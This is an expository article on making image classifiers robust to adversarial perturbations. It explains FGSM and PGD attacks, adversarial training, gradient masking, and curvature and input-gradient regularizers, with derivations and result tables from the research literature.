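# Curvature and local-linearity regularization as alternatives to adversarial training

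## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and a locally linear loss

Curvature regularization and local-linearity regularization train an image classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image do not change the classifier's answer. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. These methods add a penalty that is large where the loss bends sharply around a training image and small where the loss is nearly linear. Most of them date from 2018 to 2024, and nearly all are presented as alternatives to adversarial training, which attacks the classifier at every training step and trains it on the altered images. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still call it a leading defense.

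### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In a well-known illustration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), adding a faint pattern to an image changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, even though the pattern altered each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

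To measure resistance to such changes, researchers have to limit how much an attacker may alter. They usually set an ℓ∞ (l-infinity) budget, ε. If the image x is a list of numbers and δ is the list of changes to them, no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value. Most results on this subject use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The standard budget is ε = 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, an attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, and may change all the values at once and independently. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the common budget is 4/255.

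The rule is a convenience that allows comparisons, but it leaves out rotations, stickers and much else an attacker might do. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) say in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that ℓ∞ robustness is not an end goal for security. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test images that a named attack has perturbed within a stated budget.

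Ordinary training produces almost no robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a large CIFAR-10 network the normal way and got 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. For the same perturbation size, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists 98 defended models published from 2018 to 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that these models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The most robust model on the list reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

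### One gradient step: FGSM

Most attacks start from the input gradient g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It has one entry per input value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation computes g as well as the weight gradients used for training.

Suppose for a moment that the loss ℓ is exactly linear around x. Then

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

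where d is the number of input values. Each term contains only its own δᵢ, so the attacker can maximize the terms one at a time. With δᵢ confined between −ε and +ε, the product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = +ε for a positive gᵢ and δᵢ = −ε for a negative one, and its value is then ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation within the whole budget is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁ for short. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Only the signs of the slopes matter: a pixel with a tiny slope moves just as far as a pixel with a steep one.

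Such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across all the inputs. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the loss rises by about 96 times the average size of a slope. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the slopes were equally large, flipping every pixel up or down by ε at random would typically move the loss about √3,072 ≈ 55 times less than FGSM does.

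For logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, the derivation of FGSM holds exactly because the score is linear in the input. FGSM therefore gives the strongest possible attack for a given ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

### Many gradient steps: PGD

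A deep network's loss is not linear, and the slope at x may mislead about what happens eight pixel levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient at x) ).

α is the step size, and Π clips any value more than ε from the original image back to the edge of the budget. PGD-k means k such steps. The attack increases the loss, but is called descent because it descends on the negative loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2 pixel levels each at ε = 8, starting from a random point inside the budget. The steps add up to 14 levels, so the attack can move from the image to the edge of the budget and still change direction.

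Attacks that take more steps find more errors. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Their evidence on whether PGD comes near the true worst case is experimental. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

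Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the optimal perturbation is NP-hard. The robust accuracy measured with any attack is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training writes the attack into the training objective. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two levels: choose the weights θ to minimize the average, over images x with labels y, of

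max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ within the budget.

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the inputs it returns. In practice, each update perturbs a batch of images, holds the perturbations fixed and takes one gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a typical network, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

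Adversarial training takes more computation than standard training because every attack step needs an input gradient. Computing that gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as the weight gradient.

| Training method | Passes for the attack | Passes for the weights | Total per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
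| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD-k | k | 1 | k + 1 |

A random starting point adds nothing to the count, because drawing noise needs no gradient. Some papers quote a slowdown of k instead of k + 1. *Fast is better than free* (2020), for instance, describes PGD training as "typically N times slower" for N attack steps. The difference hardly matters for seven or ten steps, and measured running times roughly match either figure. The backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also compute the input gradient. Shafahi and colleagues used this to save computation by training several times in a row on the same batch, updating the weights and perturbation together with one pass per update.

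The other obvious way to reduce computation is to use FGSM as the training attack, which is how adversarial training of this kind began. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and on handwritten digits the error rate on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested against the same one-step attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM training at large ε gave no robustness against PGD. It did better at small ε, which they attribute to the loss often being close enough to linear for one step to find nearly what PGD finds.

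### Gradient masking

A network can resist an attack without being robust. Suppose an image has a single pixel, and the loss is 0.2 at the pixel's current value and rises by 0.1 for each level the pixel increases. A two-class classifier errs once the loss passes log 2, about 0.69, so raising the pixel by five levels causes an error. With a budget of eight levels, FGSM causes this error in one step, because the slope is positive and the attack therefore raises the pixel by eight levels, where the loss is 1.0.

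Rounding the input before it reaches the classifier turns the loss from a ramp into a staircase. Raising the pixel by five levels still fools the classifier, but the slope is zero on the flat part of each stair, so FGSM has no direction to move in and returns the original image. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses a version of this example to defeat CLEVER, a robustness score that relies on sampled gradients. Its staircase has 255 steps and changes the model only by reducing its precision to 8 bits.

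A small dent in the loss defeats FGSM just as well as a stair. If the loss dips slightly just above the pixel's current value and then resumes its climb, the gradient at the image has the wrong sign, and FGSM moves the pixel down by eight levels, where the attack fails. PGD may step out of one small dent, but a surface covered with dents will trap it too.

All of these are cases of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack, though adversarial inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes gradient masking in a more recent defense, whose loss surface is "extremely 'spiky'", with many local minima that stall gradient-based attacks. No test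 for gradient masking is certain because, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out, a failed attack may only mean that nobody has yet found the right one.

Gradient masking can arise without anyone designing it, and this matters most for training methods that use little compute. Tramèr and colleagues observed that single-step adversarial training can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust throughout the perturbation budget, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the one-step attack finds only a harmless perturbation. They found the second in a large ImageNet classifier trained on single-step attacks. Its input gradients were larger on average than those of a normally trained copy (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss surface had curved rather than simply flattened.

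### What a linear loss would buy

If the loss were exactly linear across the whole perturbation budget, the input gradient would be the same at every point in it. PGD's second step would then point in the same direction as its first, and FGSM would find the true worst case. Adversarial training would need two passes per update, whatever the budget, and a one-step attack would measure robustness accurately. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that gradient masking could not occur, because the gradient at the image would predict the loss everywhere nearby.

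A linear loss does not protect a classifier unless its gradient is also small. The digit classifier that FGSM drove to 99% errors is as linear as a classifier can be, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Qin and colleagues combine the two requirements in one inequality: the change in loss under a perturbation δ is at most the change predicted by the gradient g, plus the largest gap between the true loss and its linear prediction for any perturbation within the budget. Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the predicted change is at most ε‖g‖₁. A regularizer can penalize the size of the gradient, the gap, or both.

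Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, disputed the "too linear" account, and their measurements support them. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20, a gap that could not exist if the loss were linear over that range. After a few extra epochs of training on adversarial images, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so one step had become nearly as strong as twenty. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that ordinary networks are considerably more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

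Adversarial training straightens the loss, but this might be a side effect and not what makes the network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with their regularizer, CURE, by penalizing curvature directly, without adversarial images, and measuring how much robustness resulted. Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularizer (LLR) takes a similar approach, though it still takes a few gradient steps per batch to search for the point where the linear prediction is least accurate. Such penalties aim to replace adversarial training, so they have to match the robustness of PGD training with less computation than its k + 1 passes. That computation includes the extra work they add, in particular double backpropagation (differentiating a quantity that itself contains a gradient).

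Andriushchenko and Flammarion say explicitly that they are not seeking an alternative to adversarial training. They keep FGSM training and add a penalty that encourages local linearity, so that the single FGSM step stays accurate. They aim to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. FGSM training takes two passes per update, and a fix has to add little computation to that. Catastrophic overfitting is still an active problem. Teymourian and colleagues proposed a new remedy in 2026, and they describe the loss surface early in FGSM training, before the collapse, as approximately semilinear.

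## How curvature shortens the distance to a misclassification

Where a loss bends upward, its slope grows as an attacker moves away from the image, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cause an error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues formalize this in a theorem that bounds the shortest distance to a misclassification using the size of the input gradient, the largest curvature of the loss, and how much the loss has to rise.

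### The second-order expansion

The linear approximation behind FGSM uses only the loss at the image x and its gradient g. The next better approximation adds the input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along input i changes as input j increases. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9.4 million entries. For a small perturbation δ,

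ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here gᵀδ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, the same linear prediction as before, and δᵀHδ is the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of inputs i and j.

The last term is easier to understand along a single direction. Let u be a direction of length 1 and move a distance s along it. The approximate loss is then a parabola in s:

ℓ(x) + s · gᵀu + ½ s² · uᵀHu.

The curvature in the direction u is uᵀHu, which is how much the slope grows per unit of distance. H has 3,072 mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The largest eigenvalue, ν, is the largest curvature in any direction. If every eigenvalue is zero, the parabola becomes a straight line in every direction.

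### Bounds on the smallest fooling perturbation

The theorem concerns a classifier with two classes and an image that it classifies correctly. With the usual log loss, the threshold t for an error is again log 2, where the correct class has a probability of one half. The margin c = t − ℓ(x) is how far the loss still has to rise. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that brings the quadratic approximation up to t, where length means ordinary Euclidean (ℓ2) length, the square root of the sum of squares. If c and ν are not negative, and u is now the eigenvector that belongs to ν, then

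(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖δ*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1).

The proof of the lower bound takes three steps. Write s for the length of δ*. Since δ* brings the loss up to the threshold, gᵀδ* + ½ δ*ᵀHδ* is at least c. The first of these terms is at most ‖g‖s, a value it reaches only if δ* points along the gradient. The second is at most ½νs², because no direction curves more than ν. Therefore

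½νs² + ‖g‖s − c ≥ 0.

The left side is −c at s = 0 and increases with s, so s must be at least the positive root of the quadratic, which is the lower bound. For the upper bound, it is enough to find one perturbation that reaches the threshold, since the shortest one can be no longer. Moving along u or −u, whichever makes the loss rise, reaches it at a distance equal to the same root with |gᵀu| in place of ‖g‖.

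Some algebra puts the lower bound in a more convenient form:

2c / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2νc)).

With no curvature, the lower bound is c/‖g‖, the distance needed to cross the margin c at a constant slope of ‖g‖. For ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the lower bound is 2/(1 + √(1 + 2ν)). The table gives its value for several curvatures ν, along with a simplified lower bound and the upper bound for gᵀu = 0.5, the value Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use in their plot of the bounds.

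| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound (gᵀu = 0.5) | Simplified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 0.87 | −2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.59 | −7 |
| 12 | 1/3 | 0.37 | −23 |

Raising ν from 0 to 4 halves the guaranteed distance from 1 to 1/2, but raising it to 12 only reduces the distance to 1/3. For large ν the bound shrinks roughly as √(2c/ν), so quadrupling the curvature roughly halves it.

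The simplified version of the theorem is

c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³ ≤ ‖δ*‖ ≤ c/|gᵀu|.

The simplified version is easier to read, but it only helps when the curvature is small. In the example, the lower bound becomes 1 − 2ν, which reaches zero at ν = 0.5, where the full bound still guarantees a distance of at least 0.83. For larger ν it is negative and therefore uninformative. The simplified upper bound doesn't depend on ν at all. Much of the lower bound's looseness comes from the inequality used in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' proof, √(1 + a) ≥ 1 + a/2 − a²/2. The sharper √(1 + a) ≥ 1 + a/2 − a²/8 also holds for every a ≥ 0 and would give 1 − ν/2, which stays positive until ν = 2.

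### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats the quadratic approximation as exact, which can be badly wrong even for a very simple model. Suppose a two-class linear classifier's score for the correct class leads by 3, and the lead can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance. The nearest error is then exactly 3 units away. With log loss, the slope at the image is 0.047, the curvature 0.045 and the margin 0.645, so the theorem's lower bound is 4.4 units, which exceeds the true distance. The bound fails because the theorem uses only the curvature at the image, while the curvature of the log loss grows as the lead shrinks, reaching 0.25 at the decision boundary.

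A robustness guarantee requires a bound on the curvature everywhere the attacker can reach. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes certificates from bounds on the Hessian's eigenvalues that hold globally or throughout a region, and *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the size of the Hessian throughout a ball around the input.

The theorem also uses ℓ2 distance, whereas the standard budgets limit the change to each pixel. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the two measures bound each other. But for 3,072 inputs, an ℓ2 lower bound of L guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of only L/√3072, or about L/55.

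The restriction to two classes is a smaller problem. With ten classes, an image can have a loss above log 2 and still be classified correctly, so the upper bound no longer holds. The lower bound still holds, as far as the quadratic approximation can be trusted, because a misclassified image always has a loss of at least log 2.

The bounds shrink as ν grows "when the other parameters are kept fixed", in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' words, but training changes those parameters too. The gradient matters most here. In the example above, if training lowers ν from 4 to 1.5 but doubles the gradient from 1 to 2, the lower bound falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The image may then be easier to attack even though the loss has less curvature.

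Leaving the gradient out of such a formula can produce large errors. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a robustness certificate based on the curvature of a network's last layer. The certificate omits the first-order term on the grounds that training has reached a minimum. But at a minimum only the average gradient over the training set is zero, and individual examples can still have large gradients. In Opazo's example, the certificate underestimated the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210.

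### Why the exact Hessian misses most of the bending

Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two cases, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its logits, the class scores that softmax turns into probabilities, are linear in the pixels. The space of images splits into many regions where this holds, and inside each one the Hessian of every logit is exactly zero. The borders between regions have no volume, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

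The loss itself keeps some curvature, because the softmax and the logarithm are curved. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the exact formula for a ReLU network,

H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ,

where W holds the gradients of the logits and p the class probabilities. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, had already proved that this matrix has no negative eigenvalues and that its rank is at most the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, at most ten of the 3,072 eigenvalues can differ from zero.

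These ten also become very small when the network is confident. With two classes, the middle factor reduces to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. So unless the logit gradients are very large, the exact Hessian at a confidently classified image is close to zero, even if several ReLUs switch a few pixel levels away and the loss starts to rise steeply.

In a one-pixel example, the loss is 0.2 at the current pixel value, rises by 0.02 per level for the first three levels, and rises by 0.1 per level after that. It passes log 2 after 7.3 levels, within a budget of eight. The second derivative at the current value is zero, so the theorem with the exact Hessian gives a distance to the error of 24.7 levels.

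Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much the gradient changes over a finite distance. The product of the Hessian with a vector z is

Hz = (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h, in the limit h → 0,

where ∇ℓ is the input gradient. They keep h at a fixed size instead of letting it go to zero. In the one-pixel example, h = 5 gives a curvature of (0.1 − 0.02)/5 = 0.016, and the theorem then puts the error at 6.7 levels, close to the true 7.3. The choice of h matters a great deal, though. With h = 2 the second point lies before the bend, so the measured curvature is zero again. With h = 8 the curvature is 0.01 and the estimate is 8.1 levels, beyond the true distance and just outside the budget.

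Each finite-difference product requires one extra gradient, which is far less work than building the whole Hessian. But Singla and colleagues note that an exact Hessian-vector product also takes about as long as a gradient, so the better reason to use finite differences is that they measure curvature over a local area. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) uses the same approximation for this reason. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) distinguishes finite differences from exact products, since a finite difference that crosses a ReLU boundary reflects a change in which units are active, not smooth curvature.

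The theorem and the measurements therefore use different curvatures. The theorem's ν comes from the Hessian at the image, while the measured curvature comes from a gradient difference over a distance h, which is not exactly a matrix-vector product for a network with kinks. The measured value is probably more relevant to an attack, but the proof does not cover it.

### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

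Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, that had been trained normally and fine-tuned it on adversarial images. They made the images with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They chose fine-tuning over adversarial training from scratch so that they could compare a network with a slightly altered copy of itself.

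Their main measurement is the curvature profile, which lists all 3,072 eigenvalues in order of size, averaged over 100 random test images. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. After fine-tuning, the large ones were drastically smaller on both datasets. The axis of the CIFAR-10 plot runs from −2 to 4 and that of the SVHN plot from −0.5 to 1.5. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network would have no negative eigenvalues, so the negative range on both axes suggests that the finite differences did pick up kinks. Cross-sections also showed that the decision boundaries were flatter and further from the image after fine-tuning.

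They also measured how closely the gradient g lines up with the direction of greatest curvature u, using the overlap |gᵀu|/‖g‖. The overlap is 1 when the two are parallel and typically about 0.02 for two random directions in 3,072 dimensions. The average overlap over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after.

The theorem's upper and lower bounds coincide when the overlap is 1, and the upper bound is never more than 1/overlap times the lower. For an image with an overlap of 0.90, the upper bound is at most 11% above the lower, while at 0.43 it can be 2.3 times the lower. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the bounds approximately tight, which is more accurate for the fine-tuned network than for the original. They also used the overlap to choose a direction in which CURE penalizes curvature.

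The softmax alone should produce some overlap. Singla and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network with many classes and a confident prediction, the exact Hessian has nearly rank one and its leading eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the result applies only loosely to it. Still, the rise from 0.43 to 0.90 could mean that fine-tuning removed many of the nearby kinks and left mostly the smooth curvature of the softmax. None of the work described here has tested this explanation.

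Results from two more attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool and PGD-7, fall between the FGSM and PGD-20 accuracies given earlier for ε = 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD-7 | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD-20 | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as a paradox that the fine-tuned network is more robust yet also "easier to fool", meaning that a simple attack does nearly as well as an elaborate one.

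### What the correlation leaves open about cause

The small gap between FGSM and PGD is evidence of low curvature but not of robustness, as the linear digit classifier showed. The rise in PGD-20 accuracy is evidence of robustness, but it happened during the same training epochs as the fall in curvature. Those epochs also changed the gradients, the margins and the features the network relies on. Any of these changes could have produced the robustness, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went on to test CURE.

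Curvature at an image can fall even when robustness doesn't change. Doubling all the weights of the earlier linear classifier, which had a lead of 3, leaves every decision the same and the nearest error still 3 units away. But the classifier becomes more confident, so the curvature at the image drops from 0.045 to 0.0099 and the slope from 0.047 to 0.0049. The theorem's lower bound rises from 4.4 to 11.3 units. Comparing the two classifiers by curvature would wrongly suggest that the second is much more robust.

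Yao and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and computed the largest eigenvalue of the exact input Hessian. On test images, the network trained on batches of 512 had an average top eigenvalue of 100.0, compared with 234.5 for the one trained on batches of 32. Its average gradient was also less than half as large. Yet its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.02 was 12.94%, compared with 31.23% for the other network. They concluded that neither measure correlated with adversarial accuracy in their experiments.

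This means that the link between curvature and robustness depends on how one measures curvature, but it does not refute Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. None of these networks was adversarially trained, and for a ReLU network the exact Hessian contains only the softmax part of the curvature, so the measurement could not detect kinks a short distance away.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, repeated the comparison at a larger scale, on ImageNet, using Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations. They averaged the gradient's ℓ2 norm and the magnitude of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue over 3,200 validation images, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

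| Training | Gradient size | Largest curvature | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | 0.00% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 0.31 | 0.79 | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (PGD-3) | 0.31 | 0.75 | 56.16% |

The averages are rough, with standard deviations larger than the averages, but the differences from ordinary training are very large. Adversarial training shrank the gradient about 90-fold along with the curvature, so these figures cannot show how much each change contributes to the robustness. The second network makes the two effects even harder to separate, because its training penalized only the size of the gradient on unmodified images, yet its curvature fell almost as far as it did under adversarial training.

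The two robust networks have nearly the same gradient size and curvature at the clean image, but their accuracy differs by 4.6 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a likely reason by comparing the networks at points between the clean image and the attacked one. A short way from the clean image, the gradient-penalized network's curvature rose well above the adversarially trained network's, and its loss and gradient ended up higher too.

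## Penalizing the size of the input gradient

The gradient penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used on ImageNet is a multiple λ of the size of the input gradient, added to the ordinary loss:

ℓ(x) + λ‖g‖.

Penalizing the size of the input gradient is the simplest way to make the loss flatter around a training image. Versions of the penalty differ in which norm they use and whether they square it. A larger penalty weight λ makes the gradient smaller and usually lowers clean accuracy.

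### From generalization to adversarial defense

Drucker and LeCun introduced the penalty in the early 1990s to help networks generalize. Their training method, double backpropagation, uses one backward pass to compute the input gradient g. Because g depends on the weights, a second backward pass differentiates the penalty through the computation of g to find how each weight should change.

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalized the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient in small convolutional networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They knew of no earlier analysis of this penalty as a defense against attacks. The penalized networks held up well against FGSM images made to fool other networks. They generally did better than FGSM-trained networks when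 ε exceeded 0.3, the value used in FGSM training.

But FGSM images made against the penalized networks themselves did fool them. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose λ based on accuracy on transferred images, which favors the kind of robustness they found. They did not use accuracy to measure robustness to multi-step attacks, because the altered images often came to resemble the attack's target class. Their results are therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has access to the network and takes many steps.

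### Which norm for which budget

If the loss is linear, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise it by ε‖g‖₁, as the derivation of FGSM showed. With an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, in general, an attack limited in ℓp norm raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm to penalize is this ℓq norm, called the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for the standard ℓ∞ budgets.

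The choice of norm can matter a lot in principle. Two gradients over 3,072 inputs can both have ℓ2 length 1, with one concentrated on a single input and the other spread evenly over all of them. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and about 55, so an attacker with ε = 8/255 raises the loss by 0.03 in the first case and 1.74 in the second.

The difference was small in real networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on either norm of the gradient, and found that the gradient's average ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes were almost exactly proportional. Networks with equal clean accuracy were about equally vulnerable under either penalty.

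### Why the penalty matches one-step adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. If the loss is linear within the budget, their objective is

½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(x + δ) = ½ℓ(x) + ½(ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁) = ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

This is a gradient penalty with λ = ε/2. Training on FGSM images alone gives λ = ε.

To first order, FGSM training also updates the weights as the gradient penalty would, without double backpropagation. It holds δ = ε · sign(g) fixed while it changes the weights, and the first-order rise in loss along this fixed δ is ε times the sum of sign(gᵢ)gᵢ. As long as no gᵢ changes sign, the derivative of that sum with respect to the weights equals the derivative of ‖g‖₁. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) draws the same connection and implements its penalty by modifying one-step adversarial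 training.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence by training the same small CIFAR-10 network at many penalty strengths. Gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training gave nearly the same results, and PGD-7 training gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But their test attacks could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels, while the standard budget is 8 levels. They acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for larger perturbations.

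They also found that gradients kept shrinking on the training images while growing on the test images, a weakness of any penalty applied only at training images.

### What a small gradient leaves out

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, put the limits of the penalty into one inequality. Let ℓ₀ be a loss below which the classifier is always right, and let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its linear prediction within the budget. No perturbation of size ε or less can cause an error if

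ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖g‖,

with ‖g‖ in the dual norm. A network is therefore safe at x if its loss is low, its gradient is small and the linear prediction is accurate. The penalty acts directly only on the size of the gradient.

In the earlier one-pixel example with a bend, the loss bends upward three levels from the image and causes an error after 7.3 levels. Extrapolating the slope at the image gives a rise of only 0.16 over eight levels, below the margin of 0.49, so the image looks safe. But the true loss at eight levels is 0.40 above this linear prediction. Subtracting 0.40 from the margin leaves 0.09, which is less than 0.16, so the inequality no longer guarantees safety. Reducing the slope at the image to zero would lower the penalty without removing the bend.

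A network can also shrink its gradient by becoming more confident without moving its decision boundary, as the linear classifier with doubled weights did. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw an extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant and drops the division at test time. The test-time gradients became so small that they rounded to zero, and FGSM therefore usually returned the original image on MNIST and notMNIST. Adversarial images made against other networks still fooled the distilled ones.

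### Replacing double backpropagation with a finite difference

Finlay and Oberman avoided double backpropagation by estimating the gradient's size from two values of the loss:

‖g‖₂² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)², with d = g/‖g‖₂.

One backward pass finds the direction d. The method then treats d as a constant, so the weight update needs only one more ordinary backward pass. For an ℓ∞ budget, d is sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of inputs. On CIFAR-10 networks, the method ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

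They argue that the finite difference also penalizes curvature, since a loss that bends between x and x + hd inflates the estimate. That effect was probably slight at the distances that matter, because they set h = 0.01. With the ℓ∞ direction, this moves each CIFAR-10 pixel by about 0.05 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, if the inputs run from 0 to 1.

They trained a ResNeXt-34, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other attacks, including one that uses no gradients. In the accuracies below, an image counts as misclassified if any attack succeeded.

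| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| PGD-7 training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| PGD-7 training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

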